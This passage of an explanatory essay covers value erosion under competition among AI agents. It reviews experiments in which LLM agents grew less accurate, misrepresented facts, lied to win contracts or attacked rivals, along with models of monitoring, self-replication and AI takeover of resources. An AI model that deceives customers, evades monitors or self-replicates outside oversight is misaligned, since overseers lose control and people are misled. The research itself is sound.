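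Some agents may gain an advantage by thinking less. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent whose strategy causes a lot of suffering. The agent would be horrified if it considered this, but it never does, and it gets ahead of others who stop to check. In comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised the related worry that an AI which goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a long-run goal with superhuman skill. Christiano replied that the user's instructions could be as broad as gaining influence to use later, which leaves the details to the AI. But he added that his essay had left out another possible failure, in which some people hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

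Christiano concludes that strategy stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to serve as a starting point. He also notes that a large majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. Most of the failures on these lists would reduce the influence of good values without eliminating it, and nobody has estimated their combined effect.

### Whether digital agents could fix their values

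Waiting is a good strategy only if the agents who eventually use the resources still have the original aims. People are bad at preserving their aims over long periods. A 16th-century noble with specific wishes for the 21st century would have had no reliable way to ensure they were carried out.

Assadi explains why advanced AI systems might preserve values much better than humans do. Books get lost, and writing never captures everything its author valued, but digital systems can store complex information and correct errors in it indefinitely. Human values also change because people die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AI systems need not age or die. If an AI's goals did drift, someone might be able to restore an earlier version.

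Bostrom agrees that random errors are manageable. Uploads could check several times that a copy was identical before running it. Engineers could encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would break it, which would prevent altered machines from spreading.

But new variants can also arise as identical copies learn things, meet new ideas and mature. Uploads may enhance their abilities, add new ones or combine modules from different minds, and it may be impossible to predict how this will change what they want. Bostrom thinks preventing all this might require a static society without experiments or enhancement, which he would consider undesirable in itself. Restoring an earlier version of an AI has a similar drawback, because it erases whatever the AI has learned since.

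A 2022 essay on whether values and competition will separate argues that agents that are happy for any successor to have power have an edge, because they can skip the effort of making sure their successors share their values. Countries whose colonies broke away are a loose historical parallel. Some of those colonies became extremely influential, and so spread much of the parent country's culture. The most powerful societies today are also not the ones that try hardest to resist change.

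Agents can't be entirely careless about their successors, since those that pass on nothing of themselves leave no similar descendants. The essay therefore predicts that competition will favour an intermediate level of stability, in which values keep changing and selection keeps acting on them, though only as an outcome at least as likely as the alternatives. The same pressure would also erode bad values, because an AI devoted to making paperclips would have to check its successors as carefully as any other agent to preserve its goal. The essay estimates that a future run by minds whose values keep changing would be about a tenth as valuable as one in which humans stay in control, which is a bad outcome but better than a future devoted to paperclips.

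How much effort checking takes probably depends on whether designs are still improving. An agent can check a copy of a finished design by comparing two files, which takes almost no effort, but checking a new design means predicting what a new kind of mind will want, which is very hard. If checking reduced annual growth by one percentage point, careful agents would lose their lead over several centuries, like the group that spent money on concerts in the earlier worked example. Shulman's colonists avoid most of this problem because they send out copies of a finished design. The danger seems greatest before designs are finished, while AI systems are rapidly designing their own successors.

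Even without burning galaxies, pure expanders have an advantage because they hardly need to check that their successors still want to grow. Any that lose interest will fall behind anyway.

Not every change in values is a loss. Christiano worries much less about later generations of humans than about AI, because today's values were shaped by many earlier handovers from one generation to the next. He is less comfortable with changes caused by genetic engineering or entirely new technology.

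### The premises that decide it

Christiano's symmetry argument is hard to fault if the total at stake is fixed, agents care mainly about the far future, and their successors keep their aims. Under those conditions, good values are only a slight handicap, and patient agents could compete for a very long time without eroding them. Secure property brings the world closer to the first condition, because caring less about destruction is most advantageous when agents can use threats and conquest.

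Many people do not meet the condition about patience. Suppose humans with 99% of all resources put only a tenth of them towards the long run, while AI systems with the other 1% put in all of theirs. The AI systems would get about 9% of the long-run influence. Christiano sees this as a one-time loss that leaves the long-term part of human values competitive, and he suggests that a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. But people cannot postpone some of the things they value, such as time with their children.

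The objection also assumes that the competition ends. Shulman's colonists can turn to producing welfare because they eventually run out of galaxies to reach and can hold what they have. If rivals could always attack, or if new technology kept restarting the competition, it would never be safe to stop competing, and patient agents with good values would go on living much as the locusts do.

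## Experiments in which AI agents compete and are selected

The arguments for and against value erosion rest on theory, history and comparisons with biology. Since 2024, researchers have also tested parts of these arguments on AI agents that compete with each other. Most of these agents are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and they play simple games or sell simple services.

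Some of the experiments select among a population of agents, so that some disappear and others are copied, as in the five-step argument. Other experiments train a single model or let an agent rewrite its own instructions. These are closer to Dafoe's version of value erosion, in which nobody has to be replaced.

### Two markets in arithmetic

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems already in use evolve by natural selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the conditions for such evolution in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right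 or wrong. Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer and let them use unlimited computing. The other had no fines but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. They did not tell the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts how payment worked or that agents could go bankrupt. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

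The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a third condition that had no payments at all. These are the averages:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market, which fined errors, and keep its answers to 100 tokens in the second, which charged for tokens. At the start, the average agent was losing a little over 200 units a round in both markets. By the last round, the average agent was making a profit in the first market but still losing about 60 units a round in the second. Accuracy had little further to fall by then, but agents were still under pressure to write less.

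These changes took only about 19 replacements per run where errors were fined and about 50 where tokens were charged. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. Where errors were fined, the surviving prompts contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations". Where tokens were charged, they contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

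### How much of the change came from selection

If Claude tended to make prompts longer and more careful each time it rewrote them, accuracy would rise even if bankruptcy had no effect. To measure this, the researchers ran a condition without payments. In each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. Prompts still varied and agents still inherited them, but no prompt made an agent more likely to survive or be copied.

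Accuracy in this neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant and may have been chance, but the researchers do not rule out a real bias towards careful prompts. If there was such a bias, roughly half of the rise from 37% to 94% in the other market might have happened without selection.

The fair comparison is therefore between final rounds. Where errors were fined, accuracy ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but the rise in token use was too small to attribute to selection. Where tokens were charged, accuracy and token use both ended significantly lower. The collapse in accuracy is the most convincing result, because any bias in the rewriting seems to have pushed accuracy up.

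### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

Accuracy did not affect selection in the token market, so an agent that could answer correctly with few tokens would not have been at a disadvantage. But Claude could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers without writing out the steps, and every step used tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from either market.

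Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, which change together because they share an underlying cause. Chicken breeders who selected for rapid growth, for example, also got birds with weak legs. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew models do better at it when they write out their working. Their experiment therefore shows what selection does to linked traits, but not how common such links are. They suspect there are many, and that most will be harder to predict. They cite earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways.

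Blume and Easley's patient music lover lasts as long in the market as a patient miser, but this is less reassuring if traits are correlated. If patience and a love of music were as hard for some kind of mind to combine as brevity and correct multiplication, the market would remove the music lovers, even though it did not select against loving music itself.

Correlation can also protect a trait that people value, if the trait is linked to something that helps in competition. Some people hope for roughly this when they expect play or friendship to survive because they make workers more productive. But the protection lasts only as long as the link, which engineers may be able to break. For example, a calculator would have let the agents give answers that were both short and correct. The token market would then have stopped selecting against accuracy, though it still would not have selected for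 it.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied training instead of selection. The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as an image of competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. The models were told to stay faithful to the facts they were given.

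For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience chose between them. GPT-4o mini played the audience's 20 characters, who included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. The table shows results for a variant that usually worked better, in which they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version. The win rate is how often audiences preferred the trained model to the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

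| Setting | Model | Win rate | Problem measured | Share of texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
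| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract presents these results more dramatically. For instance, its 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. Deception usually rose with success, but from a low base, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The paper counts any figure that was not in the source as disinformation, including a death toll of 80 where the article gave at least 78.

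The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with simple demographic profiles, training still increased misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaign speeches. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. It is less clear that the false claims persuaded them. A livelier style might win customers and also lead a model to invent details, much as brevity and wrong answers occurred together in the arithmetic market.

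Each model in this experiment changed somewhat, but none went bankrupt and the population stayed the same. In a real market, the same pressure would act on a firm that kept retraining its sales agent on whatever sold best. A ban on fraud would cover some of the results, such as a pitch that falsely claimed a watch had a silicone case, but not the rise in populist speeches.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

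In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business situations. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, and the client, also a language model, saw only what the bidders said. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on how it had gone and rewrote its own instructions.

The agents won more contracts after the revision, and a larger share of what they said misrepresented their abilities. This happened even when nobody had told them that deception was allowed. However, at least 84% of sessions already contained a false claim before the revision, so competition mostly strengthened an existing habit.

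The experiment by Ying and colleagues cannot establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it. The experiment follows single agents through one revision each, so there is no population for an honest newcomer to enter. The client also had no way to check a claim or remember who had let it down before. The researchers acknowledge leaving out long-term reputation, one of the main reasons real contractors do not lie all the time.

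### Whether selection favours cooperation

In earlier work, the effect of selection depended on which model the agents used. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one player could give resources to another, who received double the amount. The group did best if everyone gave, but each player did better by keeping its own resources. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

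Over ten generations, giving rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. Even among the Claude agents, it rose sharply in only three of five runs, those in which the first generation happened to give away at least half of its resources on average. This was selection across a population, but Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out the kind of copying bias that the neutral condition in the arithmetic experiment was meant to detect. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. The agents also knew the rules, including that only the best half would survive, so some of the change may have come from strategy.

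Model makers' reputations have also changed. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models in a different game and found that OpenAI's was the most cooperative. Aggressive agents rarely took over populations that began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. They took over much more often when they started as a majority and random errors disrupted play, because an accidental betrayal can lead to repeated retaliation.

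Group size may matter more than the choice of AI model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy others who were doing better. When agents played in groups of 64, 81% to 91% of users ended up choosing selfish agents, depending on the game. The population achieved at most 23% of the possible welfare, compared with 57% to 91% when agents played in groups of four. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and such groups do so well that other users copy them. Large groups nearly always include some free riders, who do better than the cooperators around them.

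This result is worrying for markets with many anonymous participants. But the agents could not communicate, recognise each other or make agreements, all of which a permissive framework would allow.

### How far the agents were from owning anything

The erosion argument concerns minds that hold property, decide how to spend it and pay for their own copies. The arithmetic agents did none of this. An agent's balance was only a number that the researchers recorded, and the researchers decided which agents to copy and how. The agents could not spend their income on things like concerts, so none could fall behind by doing so.

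The agents in the arithmetic markets also could not use the strategy on which the main objection to the value-erosion claim depends. A patient agent that cared about correct answers and knew the price of tokens might have answered briefly until it was rich, then worked carefully. These agents did not know that tokens had a price. The experiment therefore shows how selection affects agents that cannot plan, but it does not test whether agents that can plan would keep up with their competitors.

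Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they gathered energy, died if it ran out, and could use 150 units of it to reproduce. Where energy was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. But hardly any died, and all used the same model and started from the same prompt, so there was very little opportunity for selection. The rules did not forbid force. When two agents started with little energy and no way to get more, those based on GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials. Telling them that it was a game reduced this to 17%, which suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on wording.

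Another limitation is that the experiments were short. The arithmetic populations were replaced between one and two and a half times, and the contract bidders revised their instructions once. Willis and colleagues simulated far more generations, but only by having each model write a fixed strategy in advance for a game with two possible moves. In every case the experimenters set the rules, and no agent could lobby to change them, leave for another market or offer a service that nobody had thought of. Real customers who checked the answers would also stop paying for sums that were wrong nine times out of ten.

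### Rules that name no winner

The arithmetic experiment's two payment rules, "a wrong answer costs 500 units" and "each token costs one unit", are both ground rules in the sense that they don't specify who should win or what the population should look like. Both leave agents free to answer however they like. Yet from the same starting point, and within 25 rounds, one rule produced careful agents and the other produced nearly useless ones.

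Rules are part of the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and how fast agents of its kind spread in a given environment. Setting a price changes that relation, even if whoever sets it has no result in mind. The researchers had no neutral price to choose. Computing costs money, so a rule that makes it free for agents favours those that use a lot of it at someone else's expense. Any rules a society chooses will affect which traits spread, even if it avoids choosing which agents will win.

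The same dependence on rules can also benefit people. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. When the players met only once and could not make agreements, they captured only 7% of the possible gains from cooperation. The study then simulated selection with a version of the share equation, in which models that scored better became more common. This eliminated the more cooperative models, and the gains captured fell to 2% of what was possible.

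Other versions of the test let players bind themselves or respond to each other. In one, players could propose and vote on contracts that set payments between them based on what each one did. In another, they could hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. Contracts raised the players' share of the possible gains to 80%, mediators to 70%, and repeated play with the same partners to 59%. With selection, all three rose to 99% or more. Public records of past behaviour helped much less, although in theory they should have worked as well.

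Enforceable contracts are central to a permissive framework, so this is evidence that such a framework can make selection favour cooperation, but not that selection would produce agents who care about each other. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, and most models explained their cooperative choices at least partly by self-interest. People outside the games had no points at stake, and nothing in the rules would have made the agents consider them.

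Contract law might have rescued the token market. If a customer paid for correct sums and got wrong ones, a court could order a refund, which would in effect be a fine for errors, though someone would have to check the sums.

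## Whether human choice can keep selection on the human side

People help decide which AI systems survive. Developers choose which versions to release, firms choose which to buy, customers stop paying for a system when they find errors in its sums, and engineers choose which systems to repair after a failure and which to retire. If these choices are the main force of selection, AI might come to suit people much as dogs have, even if AI systems compete fiercely with each other.

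During 2026, researchers argued in the journal PNAS about whether human choice can keep selection on the human side. In November 2026, researchers used two formal models to try to work out when human choice would be enough.

### The dispute over domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave an earlier warning in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and expected it to favour selfish systems, meaning those that preserve themselves and gather resources.

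In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) replied that whether selection makes things selfish depends on what the selectors want and who controls reproduction. Companies, regulators and customers all press for AI that is obedient, helpful and cooperative, sometimes to the point of flattery. They call this domestication. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human supervision.

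In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew nearly the same line but thought AI was much closer to crossing it. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, such programs have produced parasites, and parasites that live on other parasites. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete".

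They doubt that the comparison with farm animals is reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as fur colour and the taste of milk, which don't make an animal harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species. Anyone can also copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if a developer selects for docility, the platforms that use the model may select for engagement, and markets may reward a quick release over a safe one.

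Boudry answered in May in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and later in a letter to PNAS. He points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Selection by many people is still human selection. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred medieval crops and dogs to their own tastes, which produced variety. Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which the PNAS authors see as a step towards an ecosystem. The agents that reproduce are mostly those that score well on programming tests chosen by humans.

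*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. Müller and his colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. Testers can observe only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they would regulate for the worst case that experts consider possible.

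In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution does harm too, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. He adds that breeders have always selected for what they could see, and knew nothing of genetics until recently. That is true, but a breeder's mistake with one litter usually stays small, while a rare fault in a popular AI model is present in every copy.

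The two sides disagree less than they seem to in their exchange. Both consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They differ mainly on how soon such evolution might happen. Pilgrim and colleagues, who ran the arithmetic markets, list Ramsey and Tao (2026) among those who warn that AI may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

### Selection without a will to survive

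Boudry thinks that people who fear AI often assume it will have drives like those of animals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, traces such drives to the fact that a living thing must keep repairing and feeding itself or die. Natural selection has therefore given animals feelings that warn them before a mistake kills them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model has no body to maintain. It produces answers for people and takes its goals from their requests, so Heylighen concludes that it has no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

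This seems to fit a chatbot better than an agent that works alone for hours. One of Boudry's readers made this point, noting that the length of the tasks agents can complete has been growing quickly. Selection also does not require drives, as the arithmetic markets showed.

Domestication also leaves open what the human selectors want. Boudry grants that people may breed AI for bad purposes, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but says the harm would then come from human intentions rather than blind evolution. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will develop purposes of its own, but it is less help against value erosion, which can occur even if every AI is obedient. Dog owners could choose dogs to suit odd tastes because their livelihoods rarely depended on the dog. A firm that chose its AI this way might not last, so human buyers may select AI according to the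 competitive pressure they are under.

Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, through accident or malice. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues are less confident, because imperfect control tends to favour whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He answers that those animals were no match for human intelligence, while feral AI would face domesticated AI. People would then be safe only as long as the domesticated systems stayed capable and loyal.

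Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. The two November models at least show what one would have to measure.

### Helping humans as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao show that AI's need for people is not enough to ensure that it treats them well. One AI lineage, a family of systems with the same training recipe, might use some of its resources to help people. If people become richer and better able to support AI as a result, every lineage benefits, including those that gave nothing. The helpful lineage then grows more slowly than its rivals, because they get the same benefit without giving up any resources. Helpfulness can last only if people favour the helpful lineage over its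 rivals.

In the model, people can keep selection on the human side by choosing which AI systems to restore after failures. Copies of one system share weights, software and hardware, so a single fault can hit all of them. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts from about three months to a year. In a normal cycle, a self-directed copy spends all its resources on making more copies, while a helpful copy gives up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people. In a fraction p of cycles, a shock hits every copy, and copies carry on only if they are restored. People restore a helpful copy with probability t and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − t, so t measures how accurately they tell the two apart. AI may also be able to restore itself, and k is its capacity to do so divided by the human capacity.

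Suppose a shock comes once every 50 cycles on average, AI cannot restore itself, and people restore only helpful copies. A lineage that never helps grows faster than its rivals until the first shock and then disappears. A lineage whose copies help some of the time grows a little more slowly but survives. Because growth compounds, one enormous loss can outweigh many good cycles. In simplified notation, the share of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

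f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − t + k)/(2t − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. It rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when helping costs more. The other term subtracts the protection that a lineage can get without helping, either because people restore self-directed copies by mistake or because AI restores itself.

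The table applies the formula to a case in which shocks hit 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources.

| Accuracy of human targeting (t) | AI cannot restore itself | AI has 10% of human capacity | AI has 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% helpful | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection favours no helpfulness at all if people are too inaccurate or AI is too self-reliant. For it to favour any in this case, people have to be right more than about 85.5% of the time, even if AI cannot restore itself. If people never make mistakes, helpfulness still disappears once AI's own capacity reaches p/((1 − p)c), or about 20% of people's capacity. AI could therefore depend on people for most of its repairs and still gain nothing by helping them.

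### How the insurance can lose its value

In the model, AI could become self-reliant in two ways. One is for a lineage to invest in its own recovery, for instance in backups that it controls. Selection then favors whichever use of resources provides more protection. If people target with 95% accuracy, helping takes 10% of resources, and people can restore one copy for each copy lost, then helping provides nine units of recovery for every unit of resources given up. Once a lineage's own investment provides more than nine, selection switches entirely from helpfulness to investment. The switch would be sudden, and people might see little sign of it in advance.

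Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's chance of being restored falls as the number of copies grows. Helpfulness then disappears permanently if AI can keep growing without human aid. If it can't, shocks repeatedly reduce the number of copies, and helpfulness may return.

Lo and Zhao also consider rewards in normal times, which are closer to what Boudry has in mind. Suppose people give the copies they judge helpful a bonus worth a fraction B of what a copy normally earns. Selection favours complete helpfulness if (2t − 1)B is at least c. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a bonus of 12.5% is enough. Shocks are then unnecessary, because the extra bonus a copy can expect from helping covers the cost.

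That seems true of much of today's market, where a system that does nothing for its customers earns nothing. Whether it stays true depends on how much of AI's income comes from people. Lo and Zhao work out only what happens when human restoration is spread over more and more copies, but the same would presumably happen to human spending. If a growing population of AI systems mostly traded with each other, a 12.5% bonus from human customers would matter less and less.

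### Who pays for the checking

Finding out which systems help them takes people effort, so Lo and Zhao let people differ too. Some make the effort to evaluate AI and restore only what they judge helpful, while others restore AI indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, checking is a public good, and those who do it spend effort that the others save. In the model, the people who check then have fewer descendants, and eventually nobody does it.

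Checking can survive if enough people already do it and they keep some of the benefit for themselves. If too few people check, being helpful gives AI no advantage, so there is no benefit to keep. As AI becomes more important to human life, the benefit grows and fewer people are needed to sustain checking. Whether checking survives can therefore depend on whether AI becomes important enough before too many people stop.

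This is the least realistic part of the model. It treats careful evaluation as a trait that parents pass to their children, whereas societies usually pay for public goods through taxes or make them compulsory. Most people rely on inspectors to check their food, for example. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. The underlying problem is still real, because a firm that pays to test AI for everyone's benefit has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

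Developers currently have stronger powers than the people in this part of the model, since they can refuse to release or copy a system. Those powers can make AI helpful, but the effect may not last after the controls end. Suppose that people then restore all AI indiscriminately, shocks are rare, helping uses 5% of a lineage's resources each cycle, and a human generation lasts 50 cycles. A helpful lineage would shrink by about 92% relative to a self-directed one within one generation.

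Helpful behaviour can also decline slowly enough to mislead people. In simulations where people kept restoring AI selectively, at least 87% of behaviour was still helpful on average during the first human generation after controls ended. The long-run share was between 20% and 48%, but AI took the equivalent of 12 to 45 human generations to get close to it.

### When some help is too little

An AI population that helps people a fifth of the time may still be bad for them. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity speeds up human population growth, self-directed activity slows it, and both effects become larger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. The share of activity that must be helpful for people to benefit overall therefore depends on how much good helpful activity does compared with the harm from self-directed activity.

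If each unit of help does twice as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people need at least a third of AI behaviour to be helpful. In the table's best case, selection favours AI with only a fifth of its behaviour helpful. If AI can also outgrow humanity without human restoration, the human population eventually falls towards zero, even though people never make a mistake and AI always gives them some help.

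If AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive people to extinction in this model. As people decline, they can restore fewer systems, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. People then recover. In one simulation, this produced a cycle in which AI grew again once people were numerous.

The outcome is less certain when AI can restore itself but human support still makes a difference. More people means more restoration, which makes helping people more valuable and lets the human population grow further. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran one such case 1,000 times with the same starting point and different random shocks, and humanity reached safety within ten generations in 52% of runs. In two runs they compare, people did well when five shocks hit AI in the first human generation and badly when only one did. The extra shocks gave the human population time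 to grow before AI became too influential.

These numbers are not forecasts. Lo and Zhao say that the model's main quantities are hard to estimate, and the results depend largely on the assumption that self-directed AI directly reduces human numbers. Without that assumption, people could simply become a smaller part of a larger world, as in the earlier reinvestor example.

### What AI would concede in a bargain

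The AI lineages in Lo and Zhao's model do not plan. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* considers an AI population that acts strategically and bargains with humanity over a fixed stock of resources. He asks when people end up better off than they were before AI, a higher standard than survival.

If people get a share x of the resources, their welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

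where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1. AI raises s, so people can now be equally well off with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. They also need at least a share x̄ to keep providing the labour, institutions and infrastructure that AI relies on. AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without them. It ranges from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for complete independence.

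An AI that cares nothing for people compares two options:

- It can take everything and work at the reduced productivity θ.
- It can leave people a share x and work at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x.

Cooperation is better for the AI only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it would concede is 1 − θ. People gain only if they get more than x_h, and cooperation works only if they get at least x̄. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

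θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that s = 4. People then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. If x̄ is no larger than that, θ must stay below 0.75. At θ = 0.6, the AI would concede up to 40% of resources, and any human share between 25% and 40% would benefit both sides. At θ = 0.8, it would concede at most 20%, which would leave people worse off than before AI.

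The condition does not depend on AI's raw capability. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from both working alone and cooperating, so it makes the same choice. Better human technology does widen the range of θ over which a deal could exist. If s rose to 20, people would need only 5% of the resources, and a deal could exist until θ reached 0.95. But once AI is fully independent, it loses by leaving any resources to people, however productive they are.

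Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed. If people would lose half their pre-AI welfare when talks failed, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could hold them close to the remaining half, provided they could still do their work on so little. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37% when the AI did not care about people at all. He warns that these figures reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

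### Sanctions and scarce suppliers

People can get better terms if they can inflict losses on AI when bargaining fails. If γ is that loss as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity, the most it would concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. In the example with s = 4, people facing a fully independent AI would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. A fixed ability to do damage becomes less useful as AI produces more. Mohseni also does not consider a relationship mutually beneficial if it rests only on such threats, since the AI would prefer a world without people.

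Competition between AI systems for human partners raises the human share, but never above what human cooperation is worth. Competition between people lowers the human share, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. An average for humanity would also hide differences between groups. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls the chips that AI depends on and stays better off than before until AI is 92% independent. Everyone else already needs AI to care about them a great deal when it is 50% independent, partly because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose.

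An AI that no longer needs people might still leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that people would then lose nothing if talks failed. His pessimism about independent AI therefore assumes that it would want resources people also use, such as land and energy. He also argues that AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned as it became more capable, but only if its demand for resources kept growing faster than people's needs shrank. If AI's goals were easy to satisfy, or if human productivity kept pace with AI's, moderate care would be enough.

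Mohseni also discusses domestication but warns that people could become the domesticated partner. Horses were very useful to people but never had any say in the arrangement. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

### Selection among more and less caring AI

If people cannot bargain for a good share, they need AI that wants them to have one. Mohseni then asks whether such AI would survive competition with other variants. Suppose that each aligned variant leaves people a share x_a of the resources it controls, while a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned share of the population, z, changes at the rate

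dz/dt = z(1 − z)(x_a − σq)

The share equation applies here too, with the gap in growth rates equal to what aligned variants give up minus what misaligned variants lose on average through sanctions. If aligned variants leave people 25%, and monitors catch 60% of misaligned variants and take half of what they have, the average sanction is 30% and misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the average sanction is 20% and misaligned variants take over, even if they start very rare.

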